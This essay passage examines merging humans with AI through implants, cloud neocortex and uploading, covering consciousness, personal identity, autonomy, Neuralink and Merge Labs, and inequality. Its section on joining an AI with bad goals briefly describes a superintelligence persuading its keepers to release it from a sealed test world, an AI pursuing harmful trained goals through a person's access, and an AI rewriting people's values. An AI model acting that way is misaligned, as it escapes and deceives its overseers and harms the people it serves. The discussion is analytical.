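A bigger limitation for Kurzweil's purposes is that the argument covers only chips that do exactly what neurons did. His cloud neocortex would do things no neuron in Molly's head has ever done. Even if Chalmers is right that silicon can be conscious, the cloud might have no experiences, or have experiences that Molly doesn't share.

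Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, suggests an experiment that might settle the matter. Surgeons would put chips into the parts of the brain that support consciousness. If patients notice nothing missing, that is evidence that chips of that material can support consciousness. If they report that part of their experience has gone, Turner and Schneider call this a "substitution failure". Each material would need its own test, since silicon might work even if carbon nanotubes did not.

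Chalmers's thought experiment shows why passing this chip test might mean little. A chip that sent exactly the same signals as the old tissue would make the patient give exactly the same reports, whether or not she had lost anything. Failing the test would also be ambiguous, because a chip made of the right material might simply work badly. Turner and Schneider similarly think no test could show which theory of personal identity is true, because they expect a person and a functionally identical copy to behave the same way. They are more hopeful about testing for consciousness, but an exact functional copy raises the same difficulty.

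On the biological view, consciousness depends on living tissue, as digestion depends on the chemistry of the gut. A computer can simulate digestion without digesting anything, and it might reproduce every step of Molly's reasoning without having any experience. Schneider names Searle as a well-known sceptic about conscious machines, though she thinks it is too early to tell. In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg*, she says that if microchips could not support consciousness, anyone who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with them would diminish or end her conscious life. Consciousness would then be a "design ceiling" on human enhancement, while unconscious AI could go on improving.

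This matters a great deal if most of a merged mind's work happens outside the brain. Suppose the cloud adds a thousand times the capacity of Molly's brain. Her brain then supplies

1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent of the total.

If the biological view is right, the other 99.9 percent of the work involves no experience. Molly would consciously understand only what the cloud could convey to a brain of ordinary size. She might still understand far more than she does now, since most of what a brain does is already unconscious, but she would be much like a student with an excellent teacher.

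If Chalmers is right, the 99.9 percent could be conscious too, but his argument doesn't settle whether that consciousness would be *Molly's*. There might be one large mind, or Molly and a second mind, housed in a data centre, that knows her very well.

The chip test would not help much here, because it relies on patients reporting whether they have lost something they used to have. Molly never had the added layers, so she has no earlier experience of them for comparison. She could report any new experiences when engineers switched on the connection, but a separate mind in the cloud might have experiences that never reached the part of her that speaks.

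### Thinking for oneself

An implant that helped Molly understand more might still leave her less able to think for herself. Turner and Schneider define intellectual autonomy as the ability to think for oneself without relying too much on other people or devices. They discuss the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that people who outsource their memory to machines also give up an important part of their intellect, and even of their identity.

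Turner and Schneider doubt that relying on a device to think always reduces a person's autonomy. An Alzheimer's patient with a memory device can live more independently than she could without it. If the device is separate from her mind, her reliance on it counts against her autonomy. If it is part of her mind, she is relying on herself, and the device arguably makes her more autonomous, since nobody thinks a person lacks autonomy because she depends on her own memory.

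The same reasoning applies to Molly, but it leaves out who controls the implant. Even if the implant is part of her mind in the philosophers' sense, someone else could still control what she thinks. Its manufacturer might change some of the answers overnight, for example. If the implant is only a tool, the company has tampered with a reference source she uses. If it is part of her mind, the company has done something worse, because it has altered her mind without asking her. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Schneider also warns that, without legal protection, companies could sell the thoughts of people with implants and dictators could control them.

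Turner's worry doesn't depend on who controls the device. He argues that reliance becomes excessive as people use a device more often and for a wider range of tasks. A calculator is fairly harmless because people use it occasionally and only for arithmetic. Neuromedia would be available all the time, for almost everything. He fears that its users would lose intellectual perseverance, the tendency to keep working on a problem when it gets difficult. The pupils and programmers who left the thinking to AI give this fear some support, though those experiments were short.

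Turner doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, because people who used neuromedia responsibly might spend less effort on menial work and persevere with questions they cared about more. That hope is reasonable if the device handles only menial work. But Molly's implant answers every hard question correctly, so she would have to choose not to ask it the ones she wanted to work out herself.

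## Would the person survive the merger?

A merged mind might understand the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly, and the understanding might really be its own, but this would not help Molly if the mind were someone else's.

A person cannot survive losing an essential property, so Turner and Schneider write that knowingly giving one up to become superintelligent would be "tantamount to suicide". The result would be a different, more intelligent person with the original person's memories.

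Suppose Molly buys Merge, the package that moves all her mental functions to the cloud over five years. Even if the surgery is safe, the company is honest and the cloud system is conscious, whether she survives depends on what a person is.

### Merge under five theories

Brain-based materialists hold that a person is her body and brain, and that her thinking cannot move to another material. If they are right, Merge kills Molly at some point in the five years, though they may not be able to say exactly when.

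If Molly is a soul, she survives as long as her soul stays with whatever does her thinking after the merger. No instrument detects souls, so she would be taking a risk without knowing the odds. Weir (2024) points out in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that religious believers can rely on God to get them to the next world, while transhumanists have to rely on technology.

Molly has a better chance of surviving under the psychological continuity theory, which says she survives if her later memories, beliefs and character develop from her earlier ones, whatever material they run on. On this view, she would survive a faithful transfer. But Merge also improves its customers, and drastic changes to her memory or personality could break the continuity.

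The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd add the condition that a person must be able to connect her experiences into a story of her life. Molly would meet this condition if she could tell how the woman who walked into the clinic became the mind in the cloud. Turner and Schneider say this is complicated by lifelogs, devices that record someone's experiences and arrange them into a story for her. If the cloud wrote Molly's story, it might be a biography rather than an autobiography, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

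Finally, some philosophers follow the Buddha or David Hume in denying that there is a self at all, only experiences that belong to nobody. On this view, Merge would not kill anyone, so Molly can decide on other grounds, such as how much happiness or suffering the result would contain.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers. About 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. Another 12 percent thought identity was a further fact, beyond body or psychology. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. Of the respondents, 38 percent said the traveller survives and 31 percent said the traveller dies.

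### The pattern in the stream

Kurzweil is a patternist, meaning he thinks a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. An excerpt from Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019), published in Nautilus, quotes his central argument. Kurzweil says that even his neurons change all their molecules within a month, so he cannot be any particular collection of matter. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water is always new.

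He exaggerates, since neurons keep most of their DNA for life, but the argument works as long as much of the body's matter is replaced. People's minds change too. Molly at forty has few of the opinions she had at six and remembers little of that year, yet she is the same person. If she has survived the loss of most of her old matter and most of her old mind, she might also survive a slow move to silicon.

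This shows that she does not need the same atoms, but not that she can do without a brain. A brain that renews its own molecules is still the same living organ, and a rack of processors is not. The childhood example also raises a problem for Kurzweil. Molly's pattern at forty is very different from her pattern at six, so a preserved pattern cannot be what makes her the same person. Patternists would do better to base her identity on the long chain of small changes, each growing out of the one before, that connects the child to the adult.

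Patternists usually also think of the mind as software. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions that, like an equation, has no place in space or time, whereas Molly lives somewhere, gets older and makes things happen. They are right that she can't literally be a program. But a patternist can say that she is one particular running of a program, much as a concert is one performance of a symphony. A running program, like a concert, happens at a particular place and time and has effects.

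But if Molly is a performance, then a second performance on another computer is not Molly, just as two orchestras that play the same symphony on the same night give two concerts, however alike they sound.

### Two of the same person

Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android body. After the scan, he finds that he is still the man with the tumour. The android takes over Jake's life, while Jake goes to a colony on the moon to wait for his death. Both have the scanned pattern, but they are two people, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake.

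One way to repair patternism is to require a continuous path through space and time as well. This requirement rules out the android but not the man who walks out of the scanner. But it also means that scanning cannot save anyone, even if the original dies during the scan. Schneider concludes that a patternist who accepts the requirement should regard uploading as a possible cause of death.

Chalmers puts the same problem as an argument. If a digital copy of Dave isn't Dave while the biological Dave is alive, it is hard to see how killing the biological Dave would turn the copy into him. A defender of uploading can reply that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, so the copy is Dave only if nobody else continues him more closely. Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to a different body in another room, which many people find hard to believe.

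Merge does not scan Molly or create a second Molly, but once all her functions are in the cloud, the company could run two copies of them. Kurzweil regards such copying as an advantage, and Weir quotes his hope of "backing ourselves up" to avoid most causes of death. If a copy of Molly is a different person, a backup would not save her, though it would comfort her friends.

### One percent a month

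Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He again imagines surgeons replacing neurons with silicon circuits that do the same job, this time converting 1 percent of Dave's brain a month for 100 months. Merge would be somewhat faster, at about 1.7 percent a month. If Dave survives each step, he survives the whole process. Anyone who thinks Dave dies has to say which step kills him, but Chalmers can make the steps as small as a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying.

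Chalmers finds no good reason to believe the alternative, that survival comes in degrees and Dave fades away. He adds that if Dave stays conscious throughout, without a break, there is a single stream of consciousness, which he considers extremely strong grounds for saying that the same person continues.

Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but that doesn't mean he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would preserve the brain's functions, but this helps Chalmers only if preserving those functions keeps the person alive, which is what he set out to prove.

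The Lego brick example does not answer the argument from an unbroken stream of consciousness, because a Lego brain would not be conscious. Against that argument, Weir borrows an objection from Schneider and Joseph Corabi that someone could be conscious at every moment while the early moments belonged to Dave and the later ones to a new being that had replaced him. This is possible, but if nobody could ever detect such a replacement, it might also happen to Molly on an ordinary afternoon. The possibility gives her a special reason to avoid Merge only if she already suspects that her brain matters.

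It is less clear why the speed of the transfer should matter. Chalmers sees no difference in principle between taking years and taking hours, or between minutes and seconds, so he leans towards thinking that even an instant transfer would preserve the person. He is still unsure enough to hesitate before trying one. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages help preserve the person. A ship whose crew replaces its planks over many years remains the same ship, while an exact duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one.

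Chalmers's circuits only imitate neurons, whereas Molly is buying an upgrade. But he thinks a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, distinguish connectedness, the direct links between someone's memories, intentions and traits at two times, from continuity, which needs only a chain of overlapping links. Suppose Molly keeps 97 percent of these links from each month to the next, and that the losses fall evenly on old and new. After the sixty months of Merge, she has

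0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 16 percent

of the links she started with. She would be fully continuous with the woman who signed the contract and have little in common with her.

Zohny and Savulescu discuss joining two people's brains, which they think would come in degrees. They list eight factors, including how much the two share, how fast information passes between them, how far each can control it and how quickly the merger happens. A very quick merger could break the old connections while the continuity remained, which they call a kind of death for the earlier identity. They also describe Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are linked at the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. Each can report what the other sees, and Krista dislikes certain foods when Tatiana eats them. They are still two girls, so a lot of sharing seems possible without anyone disappearing. If the cloud were a second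 mind, Molly might live with it in a similar way.

### Does it matter whether she survives?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. If the company copies Molly's mind to two computers and destroys her brain, the copies cannot both be Molly, because they are separate from each other, and neither has the better claim. So, strictly speaking, Molly no longer exists. But if one copy would have been as good as surviving, adding a second elsewhere can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit asked how "a double success" could be a failure. He concluded that people should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, whether or not these make someone the same person.

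This would let Molly stop worrying about which theory of identity is true, but Weir thinks it ruins the usual case for merging. Transhumanists tell people that they will personally escape death and enjoy the future. When asked how this is possible, transhumanists answer that a person is only a pattern. Parfit held that if this is true, a person's own future existence lacks the special value she gives it, and Weir calls combining the promise with this answer a philosophical "bait-and-switch".

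The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks Parfit reasoned in the wrong direction. Someone who loves cubes and then learns that they are just six-sided solids with square faces should start valuing such solids. In the same way, people who discover that survival is psychological continuity should value that continuity. Weir answers that someone who prizes amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness can sensibly lose interest when he learns that it is only violet quartz.

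Which comparison fits better depends on why people want to survive. If they want to because they believe in something like a soul, the amethyst comparison fits better. But many people who have never believed in souls want to survive just as much, which favours Sosa's comparison.

For someone who mainly wants to understand things, Parfit's view is fairly encouraging. Suppose Molly has wondered for years why the Riemann hypothesis is true. After Merge, someone who remembers wondering, and who cares about the answer for Molly's reasons, finds out. Most of what Molly wanted has happened, even if that person is not strictly Molly. George, the machine intelligence, also understands the proof but has no such connection with her.

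But Parfit also thought that we should care less about a future person as our connections to that person weaken, and this is a problem for Kurzweil's more ambitious promise. If Chomsky is right, Molly can understand some truths only by becoming a differently structured mind, and that kind of change is likely to break the most connections. If Deutsch is right, she can probably keep far more of herself, but she also has less need to merge.

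### Surviving but no longer caring

A person can survive a change and come out of it with different loves. Vinge saw this problem even in the best future he could imagine. He thought a mind would have to grow to live forever, because otherwise, after a few thousand years, it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. The later being would be everything the original was, "but vastly more", and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have for its original self.

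Nicholas Agar makes a related argument in *Humanity's End* (2010). He does not object to moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the current human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that range, for instance to an intellect well above Einstein's. He argues that members of different species can properly value different things. In a passage that Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) quotes, he says radical enhancement is likely to produce beings who are not human, so people can reasonably judge a radically enhanced life inferior to their own.

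In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) doubts that the point about species matters much. Agar defines a species by who can breed with whom, and enhanced people might keep having children with everyone else. Blackford also argues that human values need not include remaining human. People may be frustrated by their limits, and many value a deeper understanding of the world. He mentions the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who suggested in 1984 that people might one day reach the limit of what they can understand about the universe. If so, their descendants might be grateful to anyone who had decided in advance to raise that limit.

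This is a good reply to the claim about species, but Agar has an argument that doesn't depend on that claim. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he suggests that most parents would be as horrified at the thought of not caring about their children as at the thought of being unable to protect them. Radical enhancement might leave parents able to protect their children but remove the wish to do so. *Book review* (Bronstein, 2010) shares Agar's doubts about what posthumans would enjoy. Nick Bostrom expects them to like chess and quantum physics, but they may take as little pleasure in these as most people would in picking lice out of one another's hair, as chimpanzees do.

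Nobody has evidence about what would happen to a parent's love in a mind a thousand times larger. The closest comparison is growing up. A woman of thirty understands far more than she did at six, and she has usually kept her affection for her parents even if she has lost interest in her stuffed rabbit. But human development evolved over a very long time, whereas keeping that affection in a merged mind would depend on engineers, who would have to know which parts of Molly's brain made her care about people and avoid disturbing them.

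A review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar's later book, objects that computers have already raised human abilities far beyond anything possible in the eighteenth century, and that someone making Agar's argument then could have condemned them in advance. The comparison works better for laptops than for Merge, because a laptop can change what its owner cares about only through what she reads and does with it.

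Asking Molly afterwards would not settle the matter, because she would judge Merge by her new values and might be delighted to have lost the old ones. Blackford thinks people have little choice but to decide by their current values, although these include some openness to change. That gives him a reason to prefer small changes to a single large one.

### How much should the uncertainty count?

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" because philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries. They think customers should be wary of anyone who promises to transfer them to a new material. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute, as drug companies disclose side effects. They compare this to genetic testing, where many clinics require patients to see a counsellor before and after the test.

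Merge differs from a drug in that its harm could not be measured in a trial. A trial can show that a drug harms one patient in a thousand, but it could not show how many of Merge's customers had died, because all of them would report feeling like themselves. This is a reason for disclosure, since satisfied customers in an advertisement would look like evidence that people survive the merger. In *Mindscan*, Jake learns about patternism from the salesman. But Molly could learn from a leaflet only that the experts disagree, and she would still have to decide whether to merge.

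Agar thinks the decision is easy. His argument is about whether an upload would be conscious, but it applies equally to identity. Suppose Molly is 80 percent confident that she would survive. She would then be accepting a 20 percent chance of death, when she could turn Merge down and still have every enhancement that leaves her brain intact. Those enhancements would satisfy most of the desires she has now. A reply to Agar, *Searle's Wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might mean death forbids too much to guide anyone. The rule would indeed forbid even crossing the road, but Molly's risk is far greater than the risks people accept when they do that.

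The size of the risk depends on the enhancement, even when the uncertainty about theories is the same. If Molly gives brain-based materialism a 30 percent chance of being true, Merge carries at least a 30 percent risk of ending her life. A memory chip that leaves her brain intact and her character unchanged carries hardly any risk, because defenders of the brain view and of the psychological view would both expect her to survive it. Only under the soul theory would she have no way to tell, and the same would be true of everyday acts such as drinking a cup of coffee.

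So humility is a strong reason against Merge but a very weak one against the chip. This agrees with Turner and Schneider's practical advice to add to the brain without replacing any of it. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex fits that advice better than Merge does, because it initially leaves the brain intact. But Turner and Schneider warn that even additions might end a person if they were radical enough.

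Small enhancements can also add up to a large change. Schneider imagines someone who gets a chip for working memory, years later another that connects her to the internet, and then many more enhancements. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. A regulator who only compared the customer with how she was a month earlier would approve every device. It would make more sense to compare her with the person who first came into the clinic.

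Molly could try to do this herself with an advance directive. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that people could specify before merging when doctors should disconnect them, such as after a serious departure from their core values. They also recognize a problem with this, which they illustrate with a Parkinson's patient who asks beforehand that any treatment preserve her personality. An implant relieves her symptoms but makes her more impulsive and gives her new interests. When her doctors offer an adjustment that might restore her old self, she refuses because she likes who she has become.

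She is entitled to change her mind if she is the same person, but if she is not, doctors who followed her directive would be getting rid of one person to bring back another.

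## Would merging let people keep up with AI?

The risk of not surviving a merger would matter less if staying unmerged were more dangerous. Some funders of brain–computer interfaces think it is. They expect AI to outclass anyone who doesn't merge with it, and they see merging as the best protection.

Chalmers asks what place people would have in a world with AI far beyond the human level. He finds four options:

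1. *Extinction.*
2. *Isolation.* People go on living with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world.
3. *Inferiority.* People and AI share a world, and people are the lesser beings in it.
4. *Integration.* People become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the uploads.

Chalmers's doubts about isolation and inferiority leave integration as the remaining option. He compares isolation to a country cutting itself off from progress elsewhere. He suspects that inferiority would be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster. He also thinks that even if the machines valued human happiness above everything, people's lives would lose much of their significance, as Molly feared when she pictured herself as George's revered pet.

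The argument works by elimination, so a missing option would weaken it. Chalmers starts from a world where such AI already exists, so he leaves out the options of building it much later or never building it. He also treats inferiority as one condition, though being less able is different from having less power. Patients know less than their surgeons but still decide whether to have the operation. Hanson has argued that it is more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. If they obeyed it, people might live well alongside much cleverer machines. Chalmers doubts that a far more powerful AI would have much reason to obey. That objection is serious, but integration has the same problem if the AI that people join has goals of its own.

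### Musk and Altman

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman writes that two species will fight if both want something only one can have, in this case dominance. A merger would put people and AI on "one team". Otherwise, he guesses, people will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

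Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that this assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

Elon Musk argues that faster communication with machines would keep people involved in what AI does. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, an unofficial collection of his statements, quotes him as saying in 2024 that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. He made a broader claim in court in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that achieving a symbiosis of people and AI would lead to AI that is better for humanity, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*.

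Neither Musk nor Altman holds as firm a position on merging as his investments suggest. Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he meant that machines should replace people. One sentence is thin evidence of that, but Musk was describing success for people as bootloaders, a role Altman had wanted them to escape by merging.

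Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his own head but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. His position fits the plans of Merge Labs, which wants to avoid implants in brain tissue.

A bigger problem for Altman is his evidence that the merge has already started. He writes that phones "control us and tell us what to do when", that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that search engines decide what they think. He had become badly addicted to the internet himself and had to work to resist it. If this is how the merge begins, people have so far given up control by merging.

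### Which comes first

On November 25, 2026, five days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Neuralink said it had permission to run what it calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late-stage trial a company relies on when it asks to sell a device. Just over 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company did not say how many people would join the new trial or how long it would last, and the implant remains experimental. Across all companies and laboratories, only hundreds of people have received brain–computer interfaces, according to Swetlitz, Rai and Tong in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*.

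One trial participant can already start an AI agent by thought. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes three days that Neuralink engineers spent working at the home of a man who has lost his speech. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an agent running on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, carries out the task by itself on his computer. He can also phone his wife again, using a synthetic voice. This is a great gain for him, but it puts him in the same position as anyone who already uses a voice assistant.

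Forecasts of what comes next vary. Neuralink says that healthy people could have its implants by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). The most optimistic forecast is in Bashkansky's *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026). Bashkansky left OpenAI in July for Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery, and she expects thought to be the main way people talk to AI within a couple of years. She writes that AI will then be an extension of people, rather than a brilliant coworker they struggle to keep up with.

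Even if Bashkansky is right, people would have a better way to give instructions, but the AI would still do most of the thinking. A cloud neocortex is much further off. The usual reply is that superhuman AI will help to build it, which means that superhuman AI has to come first. People would have to live safely alongside it, without the protection of a merger, for as long as the design and medical trials took, and trust it to design something that goes inside their heads. Chalmers allows for this order of events and suggests that AI systems might enhance people because their designers had made them value doing so, but those designers would already have solved the problem that merging was supposed to solve.

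### The slowest part

Suppose the merger arrives in time. Musk's figure of less than one bit per second sounds far worse than Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10, but the two are compatible. A day has 86,400 seconds. Someone who communicates at 10 bits per second for 2.4 hours, and not at all for the rest of the day, averages

(10 bits/s × 8,640 s) / 86,400 s = 1 bit/s.

People's average rate of communication is low because they spend most of the day asleep, eating or with nothing to say, and an implant won't change that. It wouldn't close the gap with machines during conversation, either. Musk compares people with machines that communicate at terabits, or trillions of bits, per second. If an implant made a person a thousand times faster, they would reach 10,000 bits per second, and a machine at one terabit per second would still be a hundred million times faster.

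Her brain would also slow down the machine she had joined. Suppose the machine part thinks a million times faster than the brain, and the brain has to do only 1 percent of the work on each problem. Compared with the brain alone, the merged mind's speed is

1 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,000,000) ≈ 100.

A hundredfold gain in speed would be wonderful for Molly. But a similar machine with no brain attached would be a million times faster than a brain, and so 10,000 times faster than Molly.

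Machines already work so fast that they are hard to supervise. OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find their proof about fluids. A person who spent one minute on each agent's work would need 167 hours, nearly twice as long as the whole project.

Molly could speed things up by letting the machine act without waiting for her brain, and competition would push her to do so. Vinge argued in 1993 that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it less able, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous versions. He was writing about AI, but requiring a brain to approve each step would also make merged people less able, and those who kept the rule would lose to those who dropped it.

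Chalmers therefore thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run. Adding to the brain while leaving it whole is the safest way to survive a merger, but it is a poor way to keep up. Keeping up requires replacing the brain, which would kill Molly on some theories of identity.

### A tenth of a percent

By Kurzweil's forecasts for the cloud neocortex, the brain would supply at most about 0.1 percent of a merged mind's capacity in the 2030s, and less than 0.0001 percent by 2045. If such a mind kept up with AI, it would be mostly because of the AI it had merged with.

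But a small part of a system can direct the rest. The hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, weighs about 4 grams, or roughly 0.3 percent of the brain. When it signals hunger, the rest of the brain works on finding food. Molly's brain might direct the cloud in the same way, supplying the wishes while the cloud works out how to fulfil them.

This is probably the best defence of Kurzweil's arithmetic, and it shows what engineers would have to achieve. The cortex serves hunger because the two evolved together in animals that starved if they ignored hunger. A cloud system would serve Molly's wishes only if its makers had trained it to. Engineers have the same task with an AI that isn't connected to her brain. Connecting her brain to the AI doesn't help her if they fail, and if they succeed, she can ask the separate AI for what she wants.

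Molly would also have to know what to ask for. Unlike a hungry person, who can tell whether she has eaten, Molly may be unable to tell whether a plan she can't follow gives her what she wanted.

### Joining an AI with bad goals

Altman's "one team" depends on joined minds having the same aims. The Hogan twins, whose brains are connected, show that joined minds need not agree, since one twin can dislike a food that the other is eating. If a company had accidentally trained the cloud part of Molly's mind to pursue something harmful, connecting it to her brain would not change that goal. It would give the AI the use of her hands, her passwords and her friends' trust.

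Extra intelligence might not improve a merged mind's goals. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a mind can be fully rational and want anything at all, in which case a merged mind could be brilliant and still want something terrible. He contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational mind would be moral, which suggests that an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality.

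Turner and Schneider, citing Bostrom, describe the control problem as the question of how people can control a system smarter than they are in every domain. Some proposed solutions would be harder to apply after a merger. Yudkowsky, for example, has favoured designs whose good values can be proved mathematically, including for every later system they build. Nobody can prove anything like this about a human brain, so a system that included one would be harder to certify.

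Chalmers suggests testing new AI in a sealed virtual world and telling it as little as possible about people, because he thinks a superintelligence that understood human psychology could talk its keepers into letting it out. A merger would do the opposite, giving the AI the fullest possible record of how one person thinks and direct access to her thoughts. Chalmers also warns against an AI that fulfils people's values by changing those values. A chatbot would have to persuade Molly to change hers, but an AI that could write to her brain might be able to change them directly, and afterwards she would say that she was satisfied.

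The best reply is that a merger needn't involve a separate AI. Engineers could start with a person and add capacity that has no goals of its own, such as Kurzweil's blank layers of simulated neurons, which would learn from the person's brain. Chalmers puts this kind of human-based AI first among his recommendations. Such minds would probably share the basic values of the people they came from, and the flaws in those values are at least familiar.

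This would be a good reason to prefer amplified people to an AI with unknown values, if the choice were still open. But Chalmers also thought that AI built from scratch might well arrive first, and it has. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how its author began studying brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software, partly in the hope of giving AI human values. He still thinks a human brain may run on a computer within a few decades, but AI has advanced so quickly that he is less sure emulation would help with AI's values.

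Vinge hoped to find amplification clearly safer, but he could not. He wrote that evolution has taught people to "regard competition in a deadly light", and that a creature built from scratch might be gentler than one descended from "fang and talon". An amplified person would presumably keep her own values, but everyone else might have good reason to fear them. For example, being human would not make a dictator any safer if he had a thousand times the mental capacity of his subjects.

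### The elite and everyone else

Vinge thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Even in the best future he could imagine, unaltered people could hope only for good treatment, perhaps with the *appearance* of being masters of godlike slaves.

Such an elite may at first simply be the rich. Turner and Schneider worry that if only the wealthiest people can afford enhancements, the gap in wealth will become a gap in intellect. This could be harder to reverse than an ordinary wealth gap, because the people ahead would also be better at staying ahead. Merge Labs says it wants to avoid this. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder, told Core Memory that the goal is a device safe and accessible enough for as many people as possible to use.

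Cheap devices would ease the inequality but could increase the pressure to get one. Suppose ten lawyers with equal chances compete for one promotion. The first to get an implant becomes the favourite, so the others get implants too. Once all ten have them, each again has a 10 percent chance, but now also bears the medical risk and pays for a subscription. Their clients may get better advice, but nine of the ten lawyers might still have preferred a world without the implants, which none of them could bring about by refusing alone.

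Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond human limits, reply that enhancement should be optional. Turner and Schneider note that transhumanists have always stressed this, and would also oppose a world in which schools, employers or governments required brain chips. But this principle is hard to reconcile with the argument that people must merge to keep up with AI. If people who don't merge face inferiority or extinction, they can refuse only by accepting one of those outcomes.

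The comparison with reading supports the transhumanists more. It is hard to hold a good job without being able to read, and most countries make children learn, yet hardly anyone calls this oppression. Pressure to acquire a skill may be acceptable if the skill is good for the person who has it. However, reading doesn't require surgery or send the publisher data about the reader.

### Who can read the device

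A brain–computer interface has to record its user's brain activity to work. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* says that participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data, which Neuralink uses to train its software. Arbaugh, the first participant, has contributed more than 9,000 of those hours. Vance dates his operation to January 28, 2024, so his recordings had averaged about nine hours a day by the time of Neuralink's report on October 1, 2026.

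The recordings clearly help the participants. In one experiment, Neuralink took a model trained for one person, kept 99 percent of it fixed, and used it for another. It decoded the second person's intentions better than that person's existing software did. Brains may therefore differ less in how they encode movement than they seem to in how they encode ideas. This also complicates consent, because if recordings from one person help a company read another person's brain activity, volunteers' decisions to share their data affect people who have shared nothing.

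So far the implants decode deliberate attempts to speak or move a cursor. Bashkansky imagines a headband that goes much further, sending her decoded thoughts to an AI every ten seconds. In her story of an ordinary morning in 2027, she is making coffee when she briefly thinks about a job candidate she will meet for lunch the next day, and the AI starts to prepare material for the meeting. She presents this as attractive, and it might be for a busy person, but she never decided to send that thought. If she had been thinking that she disliked her manager, two companies would have received that instead. An employer could also ask staff to wear a headband far more easily than it could ask them to have brain surgery.

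Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* (2026) argues that Neuralink has repeatedly avoided oversight, and asks what will happen when it advertises its chips to the general public. The magazine is openly hostile to Musk, but the question applies to any company selling brain implants. If a cloud neocortex supplied 99.9 percent of Molly's capacity, the company running the servers could switch off that much of her, and a missed payment or a bankruptcy would be enough to cause it. Turner and Schneider mention science fiction in which companies cut people off from their implants.

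### People who don't want it

Some supporters of merging with machines think people will need to do it even if AI never turns against them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine how people could keep their "collective grasp on the world" without new technology, including a faster fusion of people and machines.

Torres rejects the aim as well as the method, writing that almost no one wants superintelligence or any other digital successor to take over, and that most people don't want to live as uploaded minds in the cloud. Torres finds it highly dubious that people will change their minds once they understand what is on offer, as enthusiasts tend to assume. Altman wanted a merger to prevent a war between people and machines, but Torres asks whether a small, powerful group might start a war among people by pressing ahead against everyone else's wishes.

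The 8.3 billion figure is rhetorical, since many people do want such a future. Torres quotes one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have the time and resources to make superintelligence safe. Alexander writes that banning it forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". People can also want an implant without wanting machines to rule. Arbaugh wanted to use a computer again and loved the idea of becoming a cyborg.

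His case is the easiest to defend on the transhumanist principle of choice. He knew the implant was experimental, he accepted the risk, and nobody else has to get one because he did. The strategic case for merging is much harder to defend that way, because a merger that let some people keep pace with superintelligence would change the world for those who had refused it. Torres's article opens with a remark by Altman that if he weren't involved in building AI, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me".
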